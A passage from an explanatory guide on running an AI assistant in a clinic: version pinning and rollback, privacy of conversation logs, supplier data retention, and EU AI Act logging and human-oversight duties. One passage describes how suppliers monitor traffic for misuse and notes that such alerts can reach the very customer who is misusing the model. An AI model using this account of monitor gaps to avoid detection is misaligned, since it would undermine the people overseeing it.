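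OpenAI could restore the old version because it still had it and controlled the service. A clinic that rents a model can go back only while its supplier keeps the old version available. The clinic should therefore specify an exact version in its settings, so that the model doesn't change without notice, and plan what to do if that version becomes unavailable. Sending every draft to a pharmacist for a day might be enough as a fallback.

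The rollback changed later answers but did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. OpenAI explained the fault publicly and admitted that it should have announced the update and described it better in its release notes. Its account doesn't mention messaging individual users about particular replies. The operator of a general chatbot would struggle to work out who needed such a message, but a clinic with a log of its own patients could identify them and should contact them.

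### Private conversations in the log

A clinic can use its log to warn a patient, but the log also contains the patient's questions about drugs, alcohol or depression, and anyone who steals it gets them all. The same problem arises if the model's supplier keeps conversations, which it may want to do to detect misuse.

Some businesses avoid this through *zero data retention*, an agreement that the supplier will not store their prompts or the model's answers. These agreements usually have exceptions. For example, Anthropic may still store text to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results from its safety classifiers.

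Misuse spread over many requests, each of which may look innocent, is hard to detect if the provider doesn't store them. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began requiring businesses that used its strongest models to accept 30 days of storage. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

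Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes storing the conversations in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and reports them to the customer's staff. This suits banks and hospitals, which often have strict rules on who may see certain records, because their own employees already have the necessary clearance.

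The system went into public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system's alerts contain no prompts or answers, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations. OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing, which would send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026).

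With these designs, a supplier can look for patterns without its employees reading the text. They work less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the alert may go to the person it concerns. For example, the business customer whose traffic contained the child-abuse material would have had to investigate itself.

This monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen logins, so it won't detect a clinic's incorrect ibuprofen advice. The clinic has to search its own log for medical errors, and keeping that log for 30 days may not be long enough. Anthropic found the January incident in August, in its own test records, which it had kept. If a leaflet is wrong for 90 days and the clinic keeps its log for 30, staff can trace only about a third of the patients who received bad advice.

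As a compromise, the clinic could delete the full conversations after a set period but keep a shorter record of which patients received answers based on each version of a leaflet. Staff could still contact everyone affected, though they could no longer see exactly what each person had read. Even the short record would show that a patient asked about warfarin, so the clinic should encrypt it and record who opens it.

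### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging and human oversight for *high-risk* systems, which include many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A chatbot that gives opening hours is not high-risk, but one that advises patients on their medicines may count as a medical device. It would then generally be high-risk if medical device rules require an outside body to assess it.

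Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, so a clinic would have to decide for itself whether to store drafts and filter versions. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. Both must keep any logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

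The Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not include a general rule that a person must approve every answer, so a clinic might comply by having trained staff monitor the assistant and stop it when necessary.

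These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The six-month minimum can conflict with data-protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A clinic can meet both requirements by deciding in advance why it needs each part of the log and when to delete it. The clinic can't rely on its supplier's copy, which may last only 30 days or not exist.
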